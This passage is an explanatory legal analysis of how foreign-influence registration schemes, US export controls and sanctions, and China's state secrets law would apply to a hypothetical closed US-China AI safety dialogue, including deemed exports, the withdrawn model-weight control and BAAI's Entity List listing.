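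The Canadian test is broader than the British one because it covers people who act "in association with" a foreign principal as well as those who act under its direction. Its definition of a foreign principal also includes bodies that a foreign state controls or substantially owns. Tsinghua therefore probably qualifies as a foreign principal in Canada, although it normally would not in Britain. The Canadian Act has no special list of countries, so an arrangement with a Chinese ministry follows the same rules as one with a French ministry.

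Canadian universities and researchers asked for an exemption, arguing that they already followed strict research security rules. The government refused because, according to Canada Gazette's *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026), it concluded that academic work was so varied that any exemption would also shelter covert influence. It gave the same answer to the media and non-profits.

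Some commenters, including the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, warned that terms such as "in association with" could cover ordinary, low-risk contact and discourage legitimate academic work. Others wanted the terms broad enough to catch influence through informal arrangements and proxies. Officials replied that they could not change the Act's definitions through regulations and promised guidance instead. The civil liberties groups have the stronger argument about dialogues, since people who write a joint statement are plainly associated with one another, even when nobody is directing them.

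If a Montreal AI researcher joined the invented meeting and agreed with Tsinghua to send the statement to three officials in Ottawa, she would probably have to register within 14 days. She would have to identify the officials, state Tsinghua's declared objective and name her main contact there. The public register would include the contact's name and job title. It would also show that the researcher had received a payment, but not the amount. The commissioner would keep the information for 20 years after the arrangement ended.

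Those disclosures could cause difficulty for a Tsinghua professor who joined on the understanding that his role would stay private. The commissioner can withhold details that would threaten someone's personal safety, but embarrassment or trouble with an employer is not a listed reason.

The commissioner can impose penalties of C$250 to C$1 million, and must consider whether the breach was deliberate and whether the person can afford to pay. He can also offer an agreement that reduces or removes the penalty in return for compliance. Serious cases can go to a criminal court, which can impose up to five years in prison. Arrangements are generally exempt if a Canadian public body is a party to them, so a dialogue would be much easier to run if a federal department formally joined it.

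Anton Boegman is the first foreign influence commissioner. People with existing arrangements had until 3 October 2026 to register, according to McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*. Three days later, Boegman told members of Parliament that it was too early to judge compliance and that his office had concentrated on contacting people who might need to register (Bronskill 2026, *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*).

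### Australia and the conference that went to court

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act 2018 applies to people who try to influence politics or government on behalf of a foreign principal. Acting at the principal's request is enough, even without an arrangement, so the test is close to FARA's. Foreign principals must be governmental or political, but they include bodies that a foreign government substantially controls. People covered by the Act must register within 14 days, and there is no general academic exemption. Someone who knowingly fails to register and carries on with the work can be imprisoned for up to five years.

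The scheme's main court case, *LibertyWorks v Commonwealth* (2021), arose from a political conference that LibertyWorks, an Australian think tank, held in Sydney in 2019 with the American Conservative Union. Officials suggested that LibertyWorks might have to register, and it argued that the scheme violated the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The High Court rejected the challenge by five votes to two. An organiser who holds an event with a foreign political group therefore cannot count on the event's public nature as a defence.

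In 2024 the Australian Parliament's intelligence committee found that the scheme had significant flaws and needed substantial reform. The government still uses one of the scheme's better features, the transparency notice, in which officials publicly declare that an organisation is related to a foreign government. It finalised a notice about a Russian foundation on 28 May 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Another active notice covers the Australian Council for the Promotion of Peaceful Reunification of China.

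The scheme applies equally to every country, so it has no separate tier for China. A scientist can look up the published notices before accepting a partner's invitation, which is easier than trying to work out who controls the partner. But an organisation without a notice may still be a foreign principal.

### State laws in the United States

US states have begun adding their own rules to the federal ones. In 2025 Nebraska passed the Foreign Adversary and Terrorist Agent Registration Act, which requires agents of designated foreign adversaries to register with the state. The US Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia and Iran.

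The hypothetical meeting's American session is in Boston, so Nebraska's law should not affect it. If the organiser moved that session to Omaha, he would have to check whether anyone was acting there for a Chinese principal and whether the Act covered their work. A similar arrangement with a British university would not raise these questions, because Britain is not a designated adversary.

A Justice Department advisory opinion on FARA does not determine what state registration laws require. An organiser planning meetings in several US states would need to check each state's rules, even if the opinion was favourable.

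### How the registers compare with FARA

Like FARA, the British, Canadian and Australian registers require the person doing the work to disclose it. None requires proof that the work harmed the country. They differ from FARA most clearly in whom they count as a foreign principal.

| | Britain, political influence tier | Canada | Australia | FARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foreign charity with no government or political links | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
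| Chinese state university | Not covered through ownership alone | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Relationship | Direction | Direction or association | Arrangement, service, order, request or direction | Order, request, direction or control |
| General academic exemption | No | No | No | Yes, but political activities end it |
| Time to register | 28 days | 14 days | 14 days | 10 days |
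| Maximum prison term | Two years | Five years | Five years | Five years |

Of the four schemes, only FARA has a general academic exemption, but the exemption does not cover policy advice for a foreign principal. A British researcher can give the same advice without registering if no foreign power directed it. Britain's guidance on joint work is also clearer, with examples of how a foreign government can contribute information without directing the result.

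Canada's law is more precise than FARA about what registrants must disclose but less precise about who must register. A scientist who receives a paragraph from a Chinese ministry and freely decides to use it has a good argument that she need not register in Britain. In Canada, she would also have to consider whether the ministry's help meant that she was acting "in association with" it.

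## US export controls on technical conversation

Unlike foreign-influence registers, which cover people who work for someone abroad, US export controls also apply to people who explain something to a foreigner on their own account. The evaluator in the invented meeting could need a licence to sketch a chip design for the Tsinghua professor over lunch, even if the evaluator had no instructions, foreign money or political message.

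### How talk becomes an export

The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can be in a blueprint, a table of figures or a spoken sentence. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, a person "releases" technology by exchanging it orally or in writing with a foreign person, or by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it. A whiteboard drawing can be a release, as can a laboratory tour if an expert visitor could learn the technology by looking.

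Much of what people say at an AI safety meeting falls outside the export regulations' definition of "technology", so the regulations do not cover it. For example, a forecast, a view of Beijing's intentions or a proposal that both governments test new models does not help anyone build or operate anything.

Information that is "subject to the EAR" is within BIS's jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence. BIS gives each item on its Commerce Control List an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines which destinations require a licence. Everything else within its jurisdiction is called EAR99, and Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Most knowledge about training and testing AI models is probably EAR99. The likely exceptions are details about advanced chips, encryption, hacking tools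 and dangerous pathogens, and evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities work with several of these.

### Singapore, Boston and the listener's papers

If the evaluator explains a controlled, unpublished technique to the Tsinghua professor in Boston, she makes a deemed export to China, because BIS treats the release as an export to the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If she tells the British organiser instead, it is a deemed export to the United Kingdom, for which BIS requires far fewer licences.

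For the Chinese citizen who teaches at a US university, the answer depends on his immigration status. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers visiting scholars, students, tourists and businesspeople. It does not cover US citizens, green card holders (permanent residents) or protected persons such as refugees. If the scholar has a temporary work visa, telling him technical information covered by the EAR counts as an export to China. If he has a green card, the evaluator can tell him anything the EAR would let her tell an American. Even longtime colleagues may not know which he has.

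BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In its own example, a release to an Indian citizen who has become British counts as a release to Britain, even if that person keeps their Indian passport. Organisers therefore can't rely on birthplace or surname to screen guests. A Beijing-born researcher whose latest citizenship is Canadian counts as Canadian, unless she has since become a permanent resident elsewhere.

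If the evaluator gives the same explanation in Singapore, she first exports the technology to Singapore by taking it there. She then makes a "deemed reexport" to China by telling the Tsinghua professor, because he is from a country other than Singapore. The scholar with a green card still doesn't count as a foreign person if the meeting is in Singapore. Moving the meeting to a third country doesn't remove the licence requirement for China, and it can add one for the host country.

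That second requirement became more important on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that BIS now requires licences to send advanced computing items, and related software and technology, to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS believes companies in these countries may divert chips to China. The rule excludes transactions with recipients headquartered in the US if the exporter reports them, but a mixed group meeting in a hotel would not qualify. The session on chip monitoring is therefore harder to hold in Singapore than it was in early November.

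The evaluator can take an encrypted laptop with her. According to BIS, sending or carrying unclassified technology is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a specified standard and nobody else has the means to decrypt it. She must not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The protection ends when she opens the file and shows the professor a slide. Giving him the password, knowing that he will use it to open the file, requires the same authorisation as giving him the contents.

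American technology remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so if the organiser's notes record a controlled explanation, emailing them from London to Beijing is a reexport. He needs the same kind of licence as an American would, even though he is British and has never worked in the United States.

Information from the Chinese side raises fewer difficulties in Singapore than in Boston. If the engineer describes his own model's weaknesses in Singapore, and the description contains no American technology, the EAR generally do not apply. The EAR do apply in Boston, because BIS has jurisdiction over all items in the United States, whatever their origin. On a literal reading, the engineer would be exporting his company's own unpublished technology when he took it home. He would rarely need a licence for EAR99 information, but he would need one if his company were on the Entity List. It is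 hard to imagine BIS pursuing this case, but the regulations do not rule it out.

### When information counts as published

The EAR do not cover published technology, except for some encryption software and computer files for making firearms. Unclassified information counts as published when the public can obtain it and share it further without restrictions. BIS's definition includes information in libraries, on public websites, in subscriptions anyone can buy, and in material that a speaker distributes without limit at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public".

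The audience can be small and specialised, as long as an outsider could get the information if they wanted it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) reproduces an official answer in which BIS considered databases that a company had designed for specialists but sold to any member of the public.

Information shared in a closed Track II meeting does not count as published under this test. Until 2016 the regulations described a gathering as open if all technically qualified members of the public could attend and take notes. The current wording is looser, but six people chosen by an organiser are not the interested public under either version.

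Under the EAR's controls on technology, the evaluator can discuss her company's published testing method with anyone in the room. A speaker who answers questions well can move beyond the published material within a minute. If the Tsinghua professor asks why one test missed a dangerous ability, the evaluator can give any answer that is in the paper. But if she explains an unpublished fix to the test, that information does not become public just because the paper covers the same subject.

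If her company agrees to publish the explanation on an open website one evening, she can discuss it freely the next morning. Under the regulations, she does not need permission from BIS to publish ordinary unclassified technology, although her employer may refuse for commercial reasons.

Joint authors also have some protection before publication. People may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided they intend to make it public if a journal, magazine or newspaper accepts it. They may also send it to researchers engaged in fundamental research and to organisers of open conferences with the same intention. This would help the evaluator and the professor write a technical paper about common tests, but not a confidential annex for two governments, because nobody intends to publish the annex.

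### Fundamental research and company secrets

The second large exclusion covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. According to the *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

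A university researcher who is free to publish can therefore describe last week's results to a Chinese colleague. The exclusion also covers company scientists when they are free to publish their work. But once a company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, BIS treats it as subject to the EAR again, even if the finding itself has not changed.

Most AI developers review papers before release. The regulations allow a short delay to protect patent rights, and they allow a sponsor to check that researchers have not accidentally disclosed proprietary information it gave them. They do not exempt results from export controls if a company holds them back because competitors might use them. If the evaluator's employer publishes a test's overall score but withholds the prompts that exposed the weakness, only the score is public.

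The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology supplied for research. A professor can share publishable findings about chips, but this does not permit sharing a manufacturer's confidential specifications. Researchers at the University of California are warned that a non-disclosure agreement covering controlled information may make a licence necessary even within fundamental research.

Promising to keep the content of a dialogue secret can weaken a scientist's claim to the fundamental-research exclusion. Participants can agree not to reveal who said what and still publish the content, but a promise to keep the content itself secret is harder to reconcile with an intention to publish. BIS could use it as evidence that the research was restricted. Organisers often add such promises to make scientists comfortable, and company lawyers may ask for them.

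Three smaller exclusions from the EAR may help: information in published patents, non-proprietary descriptions of systems, and what an academic institution teaches in a catalogue course. The Chinese scholar can repeat to the group what he teaches his students if it is in a published patent, or if it is in a textbook and so counts as published information. Otherwise, the classroom exclusion may not cover what he tells the group, because the dialogue is not one of his university's courses.

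### The rise and withdrawal of the model-weight control

Model weights are the numerical values an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model without its developer's help. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first US export control specifically for model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule.

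The control, classified as ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that developers could not export these weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store them, and only in highly secure data centres. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, even if their training exceeded the threshold.

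Most companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". But removing a regulation requires a formal procedure, which BIS did not follow for another 18 months, so the control stayed in the published regulations during that time.

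The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. On 12 May 2026 it concluded that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told companies that the control remained legally in effect and advised them to keep checking transfers of weights, since the government has five years to act on a violation.

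BIS removed the old rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and also restricts overseas data centres. BIS said it had never enforced the old rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the new rule deletes ECCN 4E091, the worldwide control on model weights. Copies of the regulations from August 2026 still contain that control, including a provision for weights produced abroad on American chips.

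The control list no longer has an entry specific to model weights. Unpublished weights are probably EAR99, so a company still needs a licence to give them to an organisation on the Entity List or to someone it knows will put them to a prohibited use. A company that sent the largest models' weights to China between May 2025 and November 2026 could in theory still face questions about the old control, but BIS's public promise not to enforce it would be a strong answer.

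Nobody is likely to bring the weights of a leading model to a two-day dialogue, but the evaluator may want to show the group a model running on her company's servers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) describes BIS's long-standing position that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, as long as they cannot download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position for large-scale computing but does not abolish it. A demonstration through an ordinary web page should therefore be lawful, as long as the evaluator doesn't explain unpublished technology while the model answers.

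### The agenda item by item

The participants cannot give the whole meeting a single classification. They have to consider each item, and in some cases each answer.

| Agenda item | Subject to the EAR? | Control that could apply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation method | No | No technology licence. Limits on people and activities still apply | Whether answers to questions go beyond the published text |
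| Unpublished test results | Yes, if they contain technology | Usually EAR99, with a licence for listed recipients or prohibited uses. Stricter entries for some hacking and pathogen details | Whether a result helps anyone develop or operate an item |
| Model weights | Yes, unless published | ECCN 4E091 until 19 November 2026. Now the general rules on recipients and uses | How BIS would classify weights today, and how it would treat earlier transfers |
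| Chip-monitoring designs | General descriptions, no. Unpublished engineering details, yes | Entries for advanced chips, computers and encryption, with new licence rules for Singapore | Whether a monitoring feature falls under the chip's own control |
| Military uses | Policy views, no. Technical help may fall under the EAR or the separate arms rules | Arms export rules and limits on US persons' support | When an explanation becomes assistance |

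A bare test score is the easiest unpublished result to defend. A listener who hears that a model failed 12 of 40 biology tasks learns something about risk but little about how to build a model. A list of the prompts that worked, with the model's answers, is harder to defend. If the answers contain a method for producing a controlled pathogen, the evaluator has to consider the biological entries on the control list, regardless of what they reveal about the model.

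Cybersecurity results raise a similar problem. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data or take control. It has an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities to the people responsible for fixing them. An evaluator who privately tells an engineer about a flaw in his company's software may qualify for the exception, but she probably won't if she shows everyone at the meeting how a model builds a working attack.

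If the group starts discussing nuclear weapons, the evaluator may also need to consult the Department of Energy's rules on technology for producing special nuclear materials. The EAR do not cover items that another department controls exclusively, but a speaker who discusses those items is still subject to that department's rules.

The chip-monitoring session is the hardest to classify. BIS controls technology "required" to develop or produce advanced AI chips, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A feature that records how long a chip has run does not make the chip faster, so the evaluator could reasonably argue that its design falls outside the chip entry. A design that also reveals how the processor moves data, or how its encryption keys work, would be much harder to separate from controlled technology.

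Some licence requirements are less strict for conversations than for shipments. In its rules on chip-making equipment, BIS excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from the regional-stability licence requirement for China. The same exclusion may not cover advanced-chip designs, because the November rule amended that part of the regulations, so participants should check the current text. The exclusion also covers only what a foreign listener learns on the spot. If the evaluator knows that the Tsinghua professor will take the design back to a laboratory in Beijing, BIS could treat the release as part of an ordinary export to China.

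A participant can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion, but under the regulations nobody may rely on the answer as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. The applicant learns which controls BIS would apply if it had jurisdiction, but may still have to argue over whether it does.

### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes a wilful violation a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent to break the law. The statute sets these at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also ban a person or company from export transactions, which could hurt a chip designer more than the fine.

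Prosecutors have used export laws against a scientist for sharing technical knowledge. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force contract to improve drones with plasma technology. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see the project's data, and took some of it to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

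Roth's case involved military data covered by the separate arms export rules, a government contract, and warnings from university staff. An AI researcher who says slightly too much about an EAR99 test is in a very different position. But the case shows that prosecutors may bring charges over knowledge passed inside a university, even if the recipients are not spies.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

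The Entity List can make it unlawful to share technical information with a listed party, even if sharing the same information with someone else would be lawful.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that develops AI models and holds a large annual conference. It was one of the Chinese organisations most active in bringing Chinese and Western AI scientists together. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, where leading scientists from both groups agreed on a statement about "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

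A year later, on 25 March 2025, BIS announced that it was adding BAAI to the Entity List. The academy was one of about 80 organisations listed in that round, more than 50 of them Chinese. BIS linked BAAI to efforts to obtain American items to support China's military modernisation. BAAI rejected the decision and said it had no factual basis.

The public explanation was too short for an outsider to judge who was right. A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations to add, and it needs reasonable cause to believe that an organisation is or may become involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. It does not have to hold a hearing first or publish its evidence, though an organisation can ask for removal afterwards. BIS can list an organisation that has not committed an export violation. In May 2025 it warned that it might do so to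 foreign parties that trained AI models for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

An institute can host a safety meeting and also do research useful to an army, so BAAI's safety work does not disprove BIS's claim. But BIS did not accuse BAAI of misusing the safety dialogues, and the listing is not evidence that BAAI did.

A typical Entity List entry, including BAAI's, requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology. The evaluator could usually share an unpublished EAR99 test result with a scientist at an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, but she would need one to share it with BAAI. BIS often reviews such applications under a presumption of denial.

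The listing does not make contact with BAAI unlawful. Americans can attend a BAAI conference, discuss published research there and sign a public statement with its scientists. They can also listen to BAAI's unpublished findings, because the Entity List restricts only what goes to the academy. The listing does not freeze BAAI's money, as some Treasury sanctions would. Americans may still need advice about paying for services or organising a joint project, since either could involve sending controlled items.

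Employees of a listed organisation are a harder case. If a BAAI scientist comes to Singapore for the academy, giving him unpublished technology means giving it to his employer. He might say, as Track II participants usually do, that he is attending as a private individual. That would not help much if the evaluator knew he planned to use the information at work.

The Entity List also includes AI companies, such as Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer that BIS added in January 2025. The organiser of the invented meeting should therefore look up the engineer's employer shortly before each session, using its full legal name in English and Chinese, because the name on a business card may be a brand that is not listed.

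### An allowance for writing standards

Engineers from rival countries have to share some technical information if they want their products to work together. Restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, led American firms to hold back in standards meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then created an allowance for this work and later extended it to other listed organisations.

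Under the current version of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology released for a "standards-related activity" is not subject to the EAR if it is classified EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, with some exceptions for encryption and space technology. The standard must also be published or intended for publication. Because this technology falls outside the EAR, the allowance applies even when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) participates.

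BIS defines a standard broadly, as a document for common and repeated use that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes. The definition includes procedures for checking whether a product conforms. A shared protocol for testing dangerous capabilities could fit it quite well, even if no famous standards body runs the meeting.

The group in Singapore could therefore argue that its session on common tests is standards work. The argument would be stronger if the agenda described a protocol that the group planned to publish, and if speakers shared only what was needed to draft it. It would be weak if the session were a general conversation that later produced two paragraphs of recommendations. Lawyers have little experience applying the allowance to an informal AI dialogue, and the allowance would not cover controlled chip designs in any case.

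### Companies that a listed organisation owns

For years, BIS restrictions on a listed organisation did not cover its subsidiaries unless they were listed too. On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations. BIS would add the owners' shares together, so two listed owners with 30 per cent each would be enough.

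The rule has been suspended for nearly all of its existence. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The 50 per cent test will then return unless BIS acts again.

If the invented group met in Singapore in December 2026 and in Boston in late January, the rules on the engineer's company might change between the two sessions. The organiser would have to know who owned the company, including who owned its shareholders, and private Chinese companies do not always publish this. Even during the suspension, ownership by a listed organisation is a warning sign that the technology may end up with that organisation.

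### Americans who help foreign militaries

Most export controls apply to items. A smaller set applies to what "US persons" do, and the exclusions for published information do not protect people from those controls in the same way.

US persons anywhere in the world need a licence from BIS to provide support that they know will help with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or military-intelligence uses or users in the countries the rule covers. For military intelligence, those countries include China. Support includes performing a service or doing anything else to facilitate the activity. US persons here include anyone physically in the United States, so the rule applies to the Chinese engineer while in Boston but not while in Singapore.

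This restriction does not cover ordinary military uses. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending it to a much wider group of military and security users, but as of August 2026 the text still covered only military intelligence. A separate rule restricts many exports of technology and equipment to China's military.

In a discussion of AI in war, the former US official is giving a policy opinion if she argues that humans should control nuclear weapons. If she teaches a Chinese military-intelligence unit to use a model for sorting satellite images, she may be providing unlawful support, even if every technique is in a textbook. Many conversations about reliability and human control fall between these cases, because they improve safety and could also make a military system work better. It is legally unclear when such a conversation becomes support, though the speaker's knowledge of who is listening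 will weigh heavily.

Weapons themselves come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) explains that these rules cover teaching a foreigner how to design or develop a defence article, even if only orally. The State Department generally refuses licences for arms-embargoed countries, including China. The regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, define performing a defence service for a foreign person as an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad.

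The arms rules are also stricter about nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that the ITAR treats a release as an export to every country where the listener has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. The Canadian researcher who was born in Beijing counts only as Canadian under the EAR, but also as Chinese under the ITAR. A speaker who has cleared a guest list under one set of rules may therefore still need to check it under the other.

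### Iranian, Russian and North Korean participants

China is not under comprehensive US sanctions, but an organiser may want to include scientists from Iran, North Korea or a sanctioned Russian institute. Talking to them or hosting them may count as a service that requires permission from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, as under the export laws, but the government now has ten years to bring a sanctions case.

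The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most sanctions, does not allow the president to block trade in information and informational materials, such as books, films, journals and news reports. Sending an Iranian scientist a published paper on AI testing is therefore lawful. However, this exemption does not cover technology controlled for export on non-proliferation or anti-terrorism grounds.

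OFAC reads the exemption as covering only material that is already complete, not creating something new for a sanctioned party or substantially improving that party's work. In 2003 OFAC therefore told an American engineering society that it could not edit papers by Iranian authors in the ordinary way. Publishers sued, and in 2004 OFAC issued a general licence, which allows normal publishing work without applying for permission. Under it, Americans may write and edit publications with Iranian academics, but not with the Iranian government. A joint journal article fits the licence much better than a private memorandum for a ministry.

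Russia is subject to broad but not complete sanctions. Americans may generally talk to a Russian scientist who has no connection with a blocked organisation. They may not provide services to a blocked organisation, such as the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a research university near Moscow that OFAC blocked in August 2022. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked owners together hold at least 50 per cent of it, and the suspension of BIS's Affiliates Rule does not affect this. Other bans cover certain services to anyone in Russia, including quantum computing services and some information technology work. An organiser has to check both the scientist's employer and what the Americans will do for the scientist.

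The North Korean rules are much stricter. They ban most services to the country and block its government's property. Almost any North Korean scientist able to travel to a conference will work for the state. An American organiser would normally need a specific licence from OFAC before inviting one. The organiser could still send published papers under the exemption for informational materials.

An OFAC rule allows Americans to provide services connected with public conferences that residents of Iran attend, whether in the United States or a third country. If an American sponsors the event in a third country, attendance must be open to the public and the organiser must not tailor the event to Iran or its residents. The rule does not cover services to the Iranian government or to blocked persons, which could be a problem for a professor who attends on behalf of a state university. It also does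 not replace an export licence for any controlled technology that speakers release.

An international AI conference in Singapore that sells tickets to anyone could use this rule to admit an Iranian scientist, but the rule does not cover the hypothetical meeting, which is closed to the public. If the British organiser added an Iranian to the guest list, the Americans helping to run the session would have to find another permission or apply to OFAC for a licence. A foreigner who causes an American to break the sanctions can also face penalties, so the organiser should settle the question of permission before sending the invitation.

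## China's state secrets and counter-espionage laws

Americans can check the Commerce Control List for export controls before a meeting, but Chinese scientists may be unable to read the equivalent lists of state secrets because the authorities can classify those lists too. Chinese participants face this uncertainty wherever the group meets, and foreign participants would share it if the group in the hypothetical meeting added a third session in Beijing.

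Three laws would apply in China. The State Secrets Law governs what is secret and who must protect it. The Counter-Espionage Law gives investigative powers to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and its local offices. The Criminal Law sets the prison sentences.

### How information becomes a state secret

The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers seven categories of information: major policy decisions, defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, security work and criminal investigations, and anything else the national secrecy administration adds. Communist Party secrets are also state secrets if they meet the law's criteria.

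Almost every item on an AI safety agenda fits one of these categories. Model testing, for example, falls under science and technology, and China's position in the official AI talks falls under diplomacy. But a matter in one of these categories is secret only if leaking it could harm China's security or interests and an official body has classified it through a legal procedure.

The law has three levels of secrecy, usually translated as top secret, secret and confidential, for information whose leak would cause extremely serious harm, serious harm or harm. Unless other rules apply, the classification lasts up to 30, 20 or 10 years respectively, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

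The staff member who handles a matter proposes a classification, and the head of the organisation, or someone the head has appointed, approves it. Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels, while city governments can use only the lower two. These bodies can delegate their classification power to other institutions. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *Provisions on the Classification of State Secrets* (2025), an institution can apply for this power if it has produced at least six state secrets a year on average over the past three years.

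People who classify information use official lists for each field, which specify what is secret, at what level and for how long. The secrecy administration writes the lists, alone or with the ministry concerned, and circulates them only among the people who need them. It must classify any list that contains state secrets. The Tsinghua professor may therefore never have seen the list that covers his subject.

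The 2025 provisions limit what an organisation may classify. It may not classify information that is already lawfully public, that the public needs to know, or whose spread it cannot control, and it may not classify trade secrets as state secrets. A scientist who repeats a published result can point to these limits, although others may still dispute whether the original publication was lawful.

### Deciding after the conversation

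If information seems to meet the law's general test but appears on no list, the organisation that holds it must protect it before seeking a decision. Under the State Council's implementing regulations, which Yunyang County's petitions office (2024) republished, the organisation proposes a level of secrecy and refers the matter to the secrecy administration within ten working days. The administration then has another ten working days to decide. If two organisations disagree about an existing classification, they must apply the highest level that either has claimed until the dispute is settled.

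Combining data can also make it secret. The 2025 provisions require protection for combined data that reaches "a certain precision or scale" and meets the law's general test, even if no list mentions it, but they give no figure. A Chinese engineer who describes one failure of a public chatbot is unlikely to have a problem, but a catalogue of thousands of failures in models that government offices use could create one, even if each entry looks harmless.

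After a suspected leak, investigators can ask the national or a provincial secrecy administration whether the information was a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulations give the administration 30 days to answer and allow a 30-day extension, not counting time spent consulting experts. The regulations let investigating and judicial bodies request a ruling but do not provide for requests from defendants. A speaker may therefore be arrested over a seminar remark before there is an official ruling on whether it revealed a state secret, and that ruling comes from the agency responsible for protecting secrets.

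Losing control of a document can count as a leak. Under the secrecy administration's *Measures for Investigating Leak Cases*, which took effect in 2018, this applies when a secret has gone beyond the group permitted to know it and nobody can prove that unauthorised people did not learn it. If the Tsinghua professor left a classified paper in a shared conference room, that could count as a leak unless someone could prove that no unauthorised person had read it.

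### The 2024 revision and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, effective 1 May. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the legislature passed the revision after two readings instead of the usual three and kept the old definition of a state secret. JETRO's *Provisional Translation of the State Secrets Law* (2026), which the Japanese trade agency updated in March, still gives the 2024 version as current.

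The secrecy administration attributed the revision mainly to changes in technology, saying digital systems had made secrets harder to manage, according to China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024). The legislature also wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the law and added teaching about secrecy to the national education system.

The old law let organisations supply secrets to foreigners during exchanges if a central ministry or provincial authority approved and the foreign side signed a confidentiality agreement. The new law refers to other state rules, and its implementing regulations require a review and a confidentiality agreement. An informal dialogue is very unlikely to have gone through this process. Both versions ban state secrets from private contacts and correspondence, so agreeing to keep a discussion off the record does not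 make disclosure lawful.

The revision also brought work secrets, the category below state secrets, into the law. Information from the work of any state body or secret-handling institution can qualify if leaking it would have "certain adverse effects". NPC Observer shows that the October 2023 draft was narrower, covering information whose leak would obstruct the organisation's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The final wording gives officials more room to treat information as a work secret simply because a leak would be inconvenient.

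The implementing regulations require central government bodies to list the work secrets in their fields. The people directly responsible for a serious leak face disciplinary action. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the work secrets clause mainly binds government staff and changes little for foreign companies. That is a fair reading, since the clause is addressed to institutions and their employees. But many Chinese dialogue participants work for state universities or advise ministries, so the clause is much more likely to apply to them than to employees of foreign companies.

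### When information becomes "intelligence"

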